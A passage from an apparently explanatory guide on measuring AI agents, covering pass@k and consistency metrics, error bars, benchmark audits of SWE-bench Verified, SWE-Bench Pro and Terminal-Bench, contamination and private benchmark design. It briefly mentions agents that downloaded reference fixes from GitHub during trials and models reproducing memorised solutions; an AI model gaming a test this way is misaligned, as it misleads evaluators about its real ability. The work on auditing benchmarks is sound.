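$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The first is the share of all possible groups of $k$ trials that contain at least one success, and the second is the share that contain only successes. For the agent that solved the invoice task in three of four trials, these are 100% and 50% when $k=2$. Both figures are rough because they come from only four trials.

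Measuring whether an agent succeeds at least once in several runs is useful when someone can easily recognize the good attempt, as when a programmer runs five proposed repairs through trustworthy tests. It is much less useful when an agent writes five supplier reports and only one is good, because the finance director has to read them all. The same caution applies to tests that allow several submissions in one trial. McFadyen and colleagues counted a trial as successful if any submission was right, which raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points over the first submission alone, but a user who sees only one answer won't get that benefit.

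Succeeding on every run matters more when an agent works unsupervised on a repeated job. The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's work, from automation, where nobody does. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work.

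Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that targeted fixes are possible only when an agent consistently fails on the same tasks. For example, a business can send scanned invoices to a person if its agent always fails on them, but if the agent fails on a different tenth of the invoices each week, someone has to check them all.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as the average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$. A task counts as 1 if the agent always solves it, 0.36 if it solves it 80% of the time, and 0 if it solves it half the time. A task that the agent always fails also counts as 1, so this measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

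Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on a general assistant benchmark and a customer-service benchmark. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but consistency remained low and an overall reliability score improved only slightly. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. The study used one harness per benchmark and only 26 customer-service tasks, so it is stronger evidence that accuracy can rise faster than reliability than it is of how reliable today's agents are.

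### The margin of error

A small gap between two agents may also come from the choice of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set. If the true success rate is $s$, a single pass-or-fail result has variance $s(1-s)$. Averaging $n$ independent results divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the score is

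$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

On 89 tasks, an agent with a score of 60% has a standard error of 5.2 points, and one with 65% has a standard error of 5.1. If the two results are independent, their variances add:

$$SE_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{5.2^2+5.1^2}\approx 7.2$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this standard error, or about 14 points. The second agent leads by 5 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a 9-point deficit to a 19-point lead.

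This calculation ignores the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for everyone, and comparing results task by task removes much of that shared variation. Suppose each agent makes one trial per task, with these results:

| | Second agent passes | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| First agent passes | 48 | 5 |
| First agent fails | 10 | 26 |

The agents disagree on only 15 tasks, and the whole lead comes from those. If $r$ is the correlation between their results, the standard error becomes

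$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is about 0.65, which reduces the margin from 14 points to about 8.5, still too wide to establish a 5-point lead. Fifteen tosses of a fair coin would split 10 to 5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time.

Averaging several trials per task further reduces the score difference needed for a statistically significant result. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, on which two typical models would need to differ by about 11 points if the evaluator treats their scores as independent. Pairing the scores by problem reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated trials reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repetition helps so much because, in a paired comparison, chance variation between runs on the same problem is usually larger than the variation due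 to the choice of problems.

The margin of error will be too narrow if the evaluator treats related tasks as independent. Ten repairs to one software project provide less information than ten repairs to different projects. Miller found that accounting for the related questions tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

### The tasks tested and the wider class

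Suppose an agent always solves the same 50 tasks in a benchmark of 100. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 50%, and running it again will give the same score. But if the evaluator drew the tasks at random from a larger collection, another 100 could easily have given 43% or 58%. The margin of error for its accuracy on the whole collection is about 10 points, and only testing it on more tasks can reduce that margin.

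*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a benchmark's own tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider set of similar tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement typically takes about nine runs per agent, and that detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. That is enough to tell which agent has the higher benchmark accuracy on the same 500 tasks, but not which is better at other software repairs.

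NIST's document also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a standard method in other fields. In a simple version, the probability $p_t$ that an agent solves task $t$ depends on its ability $a$ and the task's difficulty $d_t$:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=a-d_t$$

The difficulties are usually assumed to follow a normal distribution. An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, and 88% of the time when its ability exceeds the difficulty by 2.

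Fitting such a model separates variation between tasks from inconsistency on the same task. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, gives an example from a reasoning benchmark. A group of models scored about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions varied more in difficulty than the fallacy questions did. The method also estimates each question's difficulty, which can reveal faulty questions.

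In NIST's tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, but with narrower margins of error. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. The benchmarks consisted of questions rather than agent tasks, so the gain in precision may differ for agents. No statistical model can turn hand-picked tasks into a random sample. If a benchmark has only typed invoices, its score doesn't show how well an agent handles scanned ones, however narrow the margin.

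### What to report with a score

A score needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and judge the uncertainty. An invented report for a command-line benchmark might look like this:

| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, high reasoning effort, default temperature |
| Harness | Name and version, with a command line and file editor but no internet |
| Tasks and grader | Benchmark version 2.1, all 89 tasks, graded by the supplied tests |
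| Budget | 60 minutes and 10 million tokens per trial, one submission, no feedback |
| Computer | 2 processor cores, 4 GB of memory guaranteed, trial stopped above 12 GB |
| Trials | 5 per task, spread over three days |
| Interrupted trials | 14% timed out and were graded as they stood; 2% crashed and were rerun |
| Average score | 62%, with a 95% margin of 8 points for similar tasks |
| Repeated success | 78% of tasks solved at least once in five trials, 41% every time |
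| Cost | $0.90 per trial and $1.45 per solved task at list prices |

The results for each task should accompany the table, because a paired comparison is impossible without them.

The cost per solved task is the cost of all trials, including failures, divided by the number of successes. It can differ greatly between harnesses with similar scores. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hard repairs, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode in 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the average cost per trial differed by less than 10% across the three harnesses.

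A single score reported with its cost still describes performance at only one budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores over a range of budgets, which would show whether an agent that leads at $1 per task still leads at $10.

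## Finding and repairing faults in a benchmark

Someone has to examine the task itself to find a fault like the one in the invoice task with the overlooked credit note. Repeated trials can't reveal such a fault. They only make the wrong score look more trustworthy, because it is the same every time.

A task's author is badly placed to find its faults alone. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who have just written a solution tend to think its choices are self-evident. For example, an accountant who always counts partly paid invoices as unpaid may write a task without noticing that the instruction never mentions them. An audit therefore needs checks that don't depend on knowing what the author meant.

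### Comparing the instruction with the grader

The auditor first lists everything the grader requires and looks for each requirement in the instruction. A requirement is unfair if a competent person could not work it out from the instruction, the supplied files and ordinary knowledge of the field. The auditor also looks for stated requirements that the grader never checks.

In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one task required the agent to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader checked for the ordinary name of a drug, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. In another task, the instruction named one data file, but the reference solution read a different one. The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had reviewed the tasks several times without catching either fault.

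The auditor then runs the reference solution in a fresh copy of the environment. If the solution fails, the fault is in the solution, the grader or the environment. This check is worth repeating after release, because websites and software packages change. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks they examined in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer. This lowered a leading open-source agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

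A rubric needs a similar check. The auditor can ask the purchasing manager to write a supplier report, then have the judge grade it. If the manager's report scores 60%, either the report is worse than the manager thinks or the rubric requires things that a good report doesn't need.

### Work that should fail and work that should pass

The next check is to run an agent that does nothing, which takes almost no effort. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket whose rules forbid changes. The right response is to refuse and leave the booking database alone. The grader checked only that the database had not changed, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

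Leaving the database alone is the right outcome in these tasks, but it doesn't show that the agent understood the ticket rules. A better grader would also check that the agent told the customer why the change was impossible. For the supplier report, the auditor could submit an empty file, a generic template and a polished report about the wrong industry, all of which should score close to zero. Claw-Eval's formula, which gives an idle agent 0.2, would fail this check.

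The auditor also needs valid solutions that differ from the reference, preferably from people who haven't seen it. One person might add up the invoices in a spreadsheet and another might write a script, and the grader should accept both. The auditor should also collect almost-correct solutions, which the grader should reject. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, varied the numbers it gave each program but not the shape or memory layout of the data. As a result, some programs passed that would have failed on other layouts, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

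Zhu and colleagues collected checks like these in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity, outcome validity and the reporting of results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and ran experiments to confirm the faults they found. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgment of the weaknesses in their design. The team chose widely used, open-source benchmarks, so these numbers may not hold for the whole field.

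They also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security weaknesses in web applications. The revision cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. The largest fault was in a grader that treated a log entry as proof that an attack had worked, even when the attack had failed.

### Reading trials and settling doubtful cases

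Some faults appear only when agents attempt the task, so the auditor also reads the records of trials. Surprising results, such as an easy task that every agent fails or a hard one that weak agents pass, are a good place to start. In trial runs of CVE-Bench, agents consistently succeeded at one type of attack. This led the team to a fault in the setup, and fixing it lowered success rates by 10 points.

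The auditor should read successful trials as well as failed ones, because only successful trials reveal graders that are too lenient. Some agents pass without doing the task at all. An audit limited to failures can catch graders that are too strict but will miss these errors, so its repairs will tend to raise scores.

When an agent fails a task, it is often unclear whether the task was ambiguous or just hard. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) offers a thought experiment for telling these apart, in which five experienced developers in the field receive the instruction without the tests. If most would understand what to produce, the task has no fault, however difficult the work is. If they could work it out only with deliberate effort, such as searching the project's history, the fault is minor. If no amount of expertise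 would be enough, the fault is major.

When the answer is in doubt, several real experts, rather than imaginary ones, should assess the task independently before discussing it, as when validating a judge. If they conclude that two answers are equally good, the grader has to accept both.

Once the auditor has repaired a task, the evaluator has to rescore the agents. If only the grader has changed, regrading the stored attempts is enough. If the instruction or the environment has changed, the evaluator has to run new trials, because the agents might act differently.

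### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known example of a benchmark that people carefully reviewed and later found faulty. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a user's description of a bug, and the grader runs tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix, so the tests may reject a correct fix that works differently.

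OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three working independently on each, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon adopted the subset as a standard measure of coding ability.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

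Of the 138 problems, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of all 138, the tests required details of the reference solution that didn't matter. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are labels that programmers attach to data. The tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the instruction never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the instruction didn't request. One instruction described a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

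The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. That is still a serious problem near the top of the scale, because if nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score anyone could get honestly would be about 84%, only 3 points above the record.

OpenAI's other reason for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified was contamination. Leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The company recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

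OpenAI retracted the recommendation after five months. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, found 249 broken (34.1%). The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* covered the retraction, which came as OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

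Agents can pass some of the tasks that this audit counts as broken. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had already reached 80.3%. If no agent could pass a broken task, the maximum would have been about 73%, even using the lower count of broken tasks. Some of these tasks had tests that were too lenient, and in others an agent may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered the original fix.

Both benchmarks drew on the histories of real software projects, where a bug report often makes sense only alongside the discussion that followed it. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write tasks specifically for testing models. This should reduce mismatches between instructions and tests, but a developer who writes both can still forget to state an assumption.

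### Auditing with AI models

Assigning six engineers to each problem is expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the search for faults. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a language model the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment description in a single request. The model compares them and reports each contradiction with its evidence and a confidence level. It can also read an agent's attempt, which may reveal that the grader rejects a correct answer because it is in an unexpected order.

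BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. That is good evidence that the faults are real, but it doesn't show how many BenchGuard missed, because the list came from BenchGuard's own audits.

BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, allowed a better test because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate faults. Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model, identified 13 of them exactly (54.2%). Five models together identified 20 (83.3%) for under $15 in total. They also produced 383 findings, including duplicates, which someone had to sort through. Tu and colleagues report that reviewing all the findings that did not match the experts' revisions took less than an hour.

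The share of findings that match the experts' revisions can differ from precision, the share that are real faults. In one task, the reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models reported this, but the experts had not revised it, so the finding counted as a mismatch. The experts had also added a rule about decimal format to a question whose judge already accepted either format. Models and experts evidently miss different things, which is a good reason to use both.

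Auto Benchmark Audit, which Wang and colleagues described in May 2026, works on a much larger scale. One agent gathers a benchmark's files into a standard form, and another examines each task using the severity test with five imaginary developers. In most of the study, the auditor was Claude Opus 4.7 and saw only the task files, without records of trials. It examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them and only minor ones in another 15.1%:

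| Type of benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |

These findings come from an AI model. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major faults it reported, from 12 leading benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and found 91% at least partly right. If the same precision held everywhere, confirmed major faults would affect roughly 19% of all tasks instead of 25.7%. The model also misses faults. Wang and colleagues compared its findings on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with repairs that the benchmark's maintainers had proposed independently. With access to records of trials, the model exactly identified 14 of 21 faults (66.7% recall), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches.

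The figure for professional work is weak evidence about open-ended tasks, because Wang and colleagues included only benchmarks whose answers they considered verifiable and excluded inherently subjective grading. A benchmark of supplier reports judged on the quality of the advice would probably have fallen outside the study. The study did include GDPval-AA, a version of OpenAI's test of professional tasks, where the auditor reported major faults in 80 of 220 tasks. But the category has only eight benchmarks, and one of them, about oil and gas, supplied roughly a third of the tasks with major faults. The figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many tasks in professional benchmarks are faulty, though it is a good reason to audit those benchmarks.

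Different audits of the same benchmark can also give very different totals. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's account of auditing all of SWE-Bench Pro, adds another estimate to OpenAI's two:

| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | What counted | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Major faults | 11.6% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% |
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
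| Wang and colleagues | Major or minor faults | 31.1% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Broken tasks | 34.1% |

Part of the difference comes from how each audit distinguished hard tasks from unfair ones, and a published fault rate means little without that definition. Missed faults must also explain some of the gap. On SWE-bench Verified, the automated audit of the task files reported major or minor faults in 57 of the 500 tasks, whereas OpenAI's engineers found about 82 faulty tasks among the 138 they examined.

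Across eight benchmarks, Auto Benchmark Audit found major faults in an average of 8.5% more tasks when it had access to records of agents' trials. Reviewers fully confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 such findings on SWE-bench Verified. An audit of the task files alone costs about $0.60 per task, so an evaluator can easily afford one before paying for trials.

Dropping the tasks that the auditor flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. This doesn't prove that the faults lowered scores by that much, because the flagged tasks may also have been harder. An auditor that can see failed trials might even mistake difficulty for a fault. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it. Repairing the tasks and rerunning the agents gives better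 evidence.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Buchanan and colleagues found and repaired faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark had gone through human review, AI audits and deliberate attempts to break its graders before release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks.

In the repair process, one AI agent gathers the task's files, records of earlier trials and users' reports. A second decides what kind of fault the task has, if any, and drafts a repair. A third challenges that decision, runs the reference solution, and checks that the repair fixes the cause of the problem rather than a symptom. The benchmark's maintainers then accept or reject the change. The result, Terminal-Bench 2.1, has repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks:

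| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction and the grader disagree | 16 | The grader rejected correct programs if the folder contained any other file |
| Something outside the task changed | 12 | The task depended on a video at a live web address |
| The environment was inadequate | 8 | Installing the necessary software could use up all the memory |

Some tasks had more than one fault. Fourteen of the 28 were new discoveries, and the others had already appeared in users' reports or an earlier audit.

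The choice of auditor mattered little as long as the model was capable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in its own company's harness, agreed well on each task's main type of fault, or that it had none (kappa of 0.80 across the 89 tasks). Cheaper models agreed less well on whether a task was faulty at all (0.55 to 0.77), and agreed poorly on which tasks had been affected by outside changes (0.21 to 0.41). To find those tasks, Buchanan and colleagues rely on rerunning the reference solution, which needs no judgement.

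The process flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the maintainers' final list of repairs, which gives a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 57.1%. Both figures are probably too high because the process helped to create that list. In a separate test, people reviewed 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks, and confirmed 12 of the 14 that the process had flagged. But the process missed faults that take subject knowledge or repeated runs to find: a wrong reference answer, a grader whose verdict varied from run to run, and a question with two plausible answers.

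When an instruction and a grader don't match, a maintainer can change either one. Buchanan and colleagues more often relaxed the grader, because adding the grader's unstated requirement to the instruction can reveal part of the solution. This is a sensible default, but some unstated requirements are worth keeping. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, but the grader rejected any change to the database itself. The maintainers kept this condition and added it to the instruction.

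The maintainers also changed the resource limits on affected tasks to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed, so that a correct solution would not fail for lack of memory. If a repair made a task easier or harder, they recorded the change and did not try to restore the old pass rate.

They then ran 19 agents on both versions. Most agents did better on the repaired benchmark, with individual scores changing by up to 12 points. On the fitted trend, an agent that scored 60% on the old version would score about 64.5% on the new one. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the total change on the repaired tasks. Agents had already been solving the task in the first row of the table, but its pass rate rose from 5% to 80% only once the grader accepted extra files.

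Repairs lowered some scores. In one document-formatting task, a broken environment had left the grader with no correct answer to compare against, and the grader had accepted bad work. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. The two weakest agents scored lower overall on the new version, probably because most of the repaired tasks were hard and these agents rarely solved them even when graded fairly.

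### Whether faults matter when the ranking barely changes

The order of the agents hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. If $d_i$ is the number of places that agent $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of agents, the correlation without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For 19 agents, a rank correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved between one and two places. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code moved the most, by three places. Some of the movement may be due to chance, since the agents ran separate trials on each version.

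The 19 agents ranged from weak to very strong, and faults in a third of the tasks did not hide these large differences. A researcher who only wants to know whether one generation of models is better than the last can therefore reasonably rely on the results. But a buyer usually compares two or three leading agents with similar scores, and a move of two places can change which one comes first. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, where weak tests had put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard entries in the wrong position.

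Whether faults change the order depends on whether they affect all agents equally. Suppose a share $f$ of the tasks is faulty, and an agent passes a share $s$ of the sound tasks and a share $q$ of the faulty ones. Its score is

$$S=(1-f)\,s+f\,q$$

Suppose 20% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty. Agent A solves 90% of the sound tasks and agent B solves 80%. If neither passes any faulty task, they score 72% and 64%, so the scores are too low but the order is right. If B passes half of the faulty tasks and A still passes none, B scores 74% and overtakes A. This could happen because B has seen the original solutions, or because its habits match the unstated preferences of the people who wrote the tasks.

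The score also matters, not just the ranking. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle refunds without supervision needs to know how often the agent gets them right, not that it ranks third. The company could trust a bad agent because its score was inflated, or reject a capable one because its score was too low. Faults can also hide progress, because further improvements no longer show once the best agents approach the highest score that a faulty benchmark allows.

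### Who should approve repairs

Repairing a task means deciding what counts as success, so whoever approves the repair can favour some agents over others, even unintentionally. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, published its own repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 before version 2.1 came out. Its environment changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%, so it had clearly found real problems. But it also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it could not view images and should not open them directly. The note suits a text-only model but could hold back one that can process images. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired all 11 tasks whose instructions Z.ai had corrected, but adopted Z.ai's repair for only four.

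Retiring a benchmark raises a similar problem. OpenAI selected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, competed on it and then told others to stop using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores. OpenAI's motive matters less because it published examples that anyone can check. Auto Benchmark Audit independently flagged both faulty tasks described above.

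Leaving everything to a benchmark's authors isn't enough either. They know what they meant to test, but they also have the blind spots that caused many of the faults, and they may not respond to complaints. The outsider who audited SWE-Bench Pro reported the results to its maintainers and got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, dropped the benchmark from its rankings before OpenAI withdrew its support.

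It is reasonable to let anyone propose a repair, including vendors and AI auditors, but leave approval to the maintainers and a subject expert with no product in the ranking. Terminal-Bench partly does this. Its AI agents can draft repairs, but a maintainer has to accept each one before the benchmark changes. It would also help if the approvers decided before seeing how a repair affects each agent's score. Otherwise, they may examine a repair more critically when it lowers the score of an agent they expected to do well.

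For open-ended tasks, the expert also has to decide which unstated requirements are fair, for example by judging whether a competent analyst would have covered ownership in the supplier report without being asked.

Maintainers should also record what they changed and why. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard needs such an audit trail, including audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Comparing the two scores shows whether an agent's lead depends on disputed tasks.

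A benchmark that depends on outside software needs repeated audits, because more of its tasks will break as that software changes. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases, each with a fixed set of tasks and a public list of changes, and the Terminal-Bench team now uses their process in its regular reviews. By October 2026, Cognition was comparing models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version.

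## Which parts of a test to publish

Outsiders found many of the faults in Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro because anyone could read the tasks. But developers can read public tasks too, and a model that has seen the answers may score well without having the ability being tested. A benchmark's author therefore has to decide which parts to publish.

### How a test leaks

Contamination means that a model has seen test material before the test, which inflates its score. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* describes an informal check from 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

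*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes two ways besides training that answers can reach an agent. The agent can look up the answer during the trial, as Liu and Han's agents did when they downloaded fixes from GitHub. The harness can also contain answers, such as in a worked example that someone pasted into its instructions. Cutting off the network prevents the lookup but doesn't remove answers the model learned in training.

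Researchers often estimate the effect of contamination by rewriting public questions and seeing whether scores drop, but scores may also drop because the rewritten questions are harder. *CleanScore* (2026) therefore includes 100 control questions that were never public, each in several versions, so contamination can't explain a drop between those versions. If a model loses 10 points on rewritten public questions and 6 on rewritten controls, contamination accounts for roughly 4 of the 10 points. In an audit of short mathematics and science questions, no combination of model and benchmark met the study's preset rule for claiming inflation. The audit could have missed a small effect, but it shows that scores on public tests aren't always badly inflated.

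Private tasks can leak as well. A commercial model usually runs on its vendor's computers, so the harness has to send every instruction there. Testing an agent also sends the vendor much of the environment, because each file the agent reads goes to the model as text. A test with the supplier report would send the vendor the request, the price lists and the draft contracts.

An evaluator can keep the reference solution and the rubric private, unless the judge is a commercial AI model. The judge's vendor then receives the criteria, and that vendor may also sell one of the agents in the test. The evaluator can avoid this by running the judge on its own computers.

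Vendors can promise not to store prompts, but they sometimes break that promise. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes planting canary tokens, which are markers that reveal when someone uses stolen text, in two million AI prompts. The markers exposed three breaches at companies that host models and showed that providers had ignored settings against data retention. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such hosts, reports in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it dropped three of them and stopped listing 125 connections as free of data retention, some only as a precaution. None of this shows that a benchmark ended up in a model's training data, but it is a good reason not to rely on a contract alone.

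### Testing without showing the prompts

An evaluator could avoid sending prompts to the vendor by running the model itself, but vendors rarely share the weights of their best models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google and several partners tried using an enclave instead. An enclave is a protected computing environment in which the hardware encrypts the memory so that the cloud company running it can't read the contents.

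*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test a model in an enclave without giving the evaluator the weights or the vendor the prompts. The vendor and the evaluator each check a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software. The vendor then uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the test, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had ever processed. It was not fully independent of Google. The model needed some proprietary code that the outside evaluator could not fully inspect but knowingly accepted, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. An agent test would be harder, because the tools and files would also need protection. For now, most evaluators of agents have to trust the vendor with their prompts.

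### What secrecy costs

If all of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks had been private, buyers could not have learned how many were broken. Its developers might have found the faults themselves, but they had released the benchmark without noticing them.

Secrecy can also hide conflicts of interest. Scale AI sells training data and runs private tests. Truong and colleagues point out that the data it sells could resemble its test tasks, which would give its clients an advantage. They don't show that this has happened, but outsiders can't rule it out without seeing the tasks. The owner of a private test may also earn money from it, which is another reason for an outside check.

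### Private content and public design

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the material used in the test, including the tasks, answers and scoring thresholds. The design is what the test is supposed to measure, how it measures it, and the evidence that the scores mean what the author says they mean.

For a benchmark of supplier reports, the private part would include each client's request, the files, and the facts a good report should find. The public part would explain what kind of purchasing advice the test covers, how the author chose the tasks, who wrote the criteria, and how closely the scores match purchasing managers' verdicts.

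Five tests, described as they stood in about 2025, illustrate the choices:

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Private questions, supervised exams | Public specifications and validity studies |
| NIST's face recognition tests | Private images | Public protocols, metrics and error analyses |
| SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboards | Private tasks and thresholds | Broad categories and general method public, specifics hidden |
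| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers | New prompts from users, public ranking formula | Public rules and voting data |
| HELM, Stanford's collection of language model tests | Public, apart from some medical items | Public, with 42 scenarios and 7 types of metric |

The SAT comes closest to the proposal. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades. Few agent benchmarks have comparable evidence, such as a study of whether high-scoring agents satisfy their users. However, the SAT's security would not be enough for AI, because a vendor's server can store the whole test, while a student remembers a few questions at most.

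NIST's face recognition tests avoid that problem because companies submit their software to NIST, so the test images never leave NIST. NIST also has no product to sell, and its reports analyze errors as well as rank the companies. This arrangement works only if vendors hand over their software, which the makers of leading AI models are usually unwilling to do.

SEAL and HELM take nearly opposite approaches to publishing their tests. Scale has subject experts write and review SEAL's tasks. It explains its general method, but outsiders can't repeat the test or study individual mistakes. HELM publishes its prompts, the models' answers and the scoring code, so anyone can check a result, but any developer can also train on the questions.

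Chatbot Arena relies more on new prompts than on secrecy. This makes memorization difficult, but developers can still learn what its voters like. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the best. Truong and colleagues conclude that the formula that turns votes into a ranking should also be private. That seems to be the wrong remedy here. Hiding the formula would not stop a company from picking its best version, but requiring it to publish every result would. Readers also need to know how a score was calculated to understand what it means.

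### Whether uncertainty discourages gaming

Economists have a more general argument for hiding part of a test. Developers who don't know exactly what will count have less reason to focus on some kinds of performance and neglect others. Truong and colleagues draw on a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in which an employer rewards a worker for several kinds of performance but doesn't reveal how much weight each one gets.

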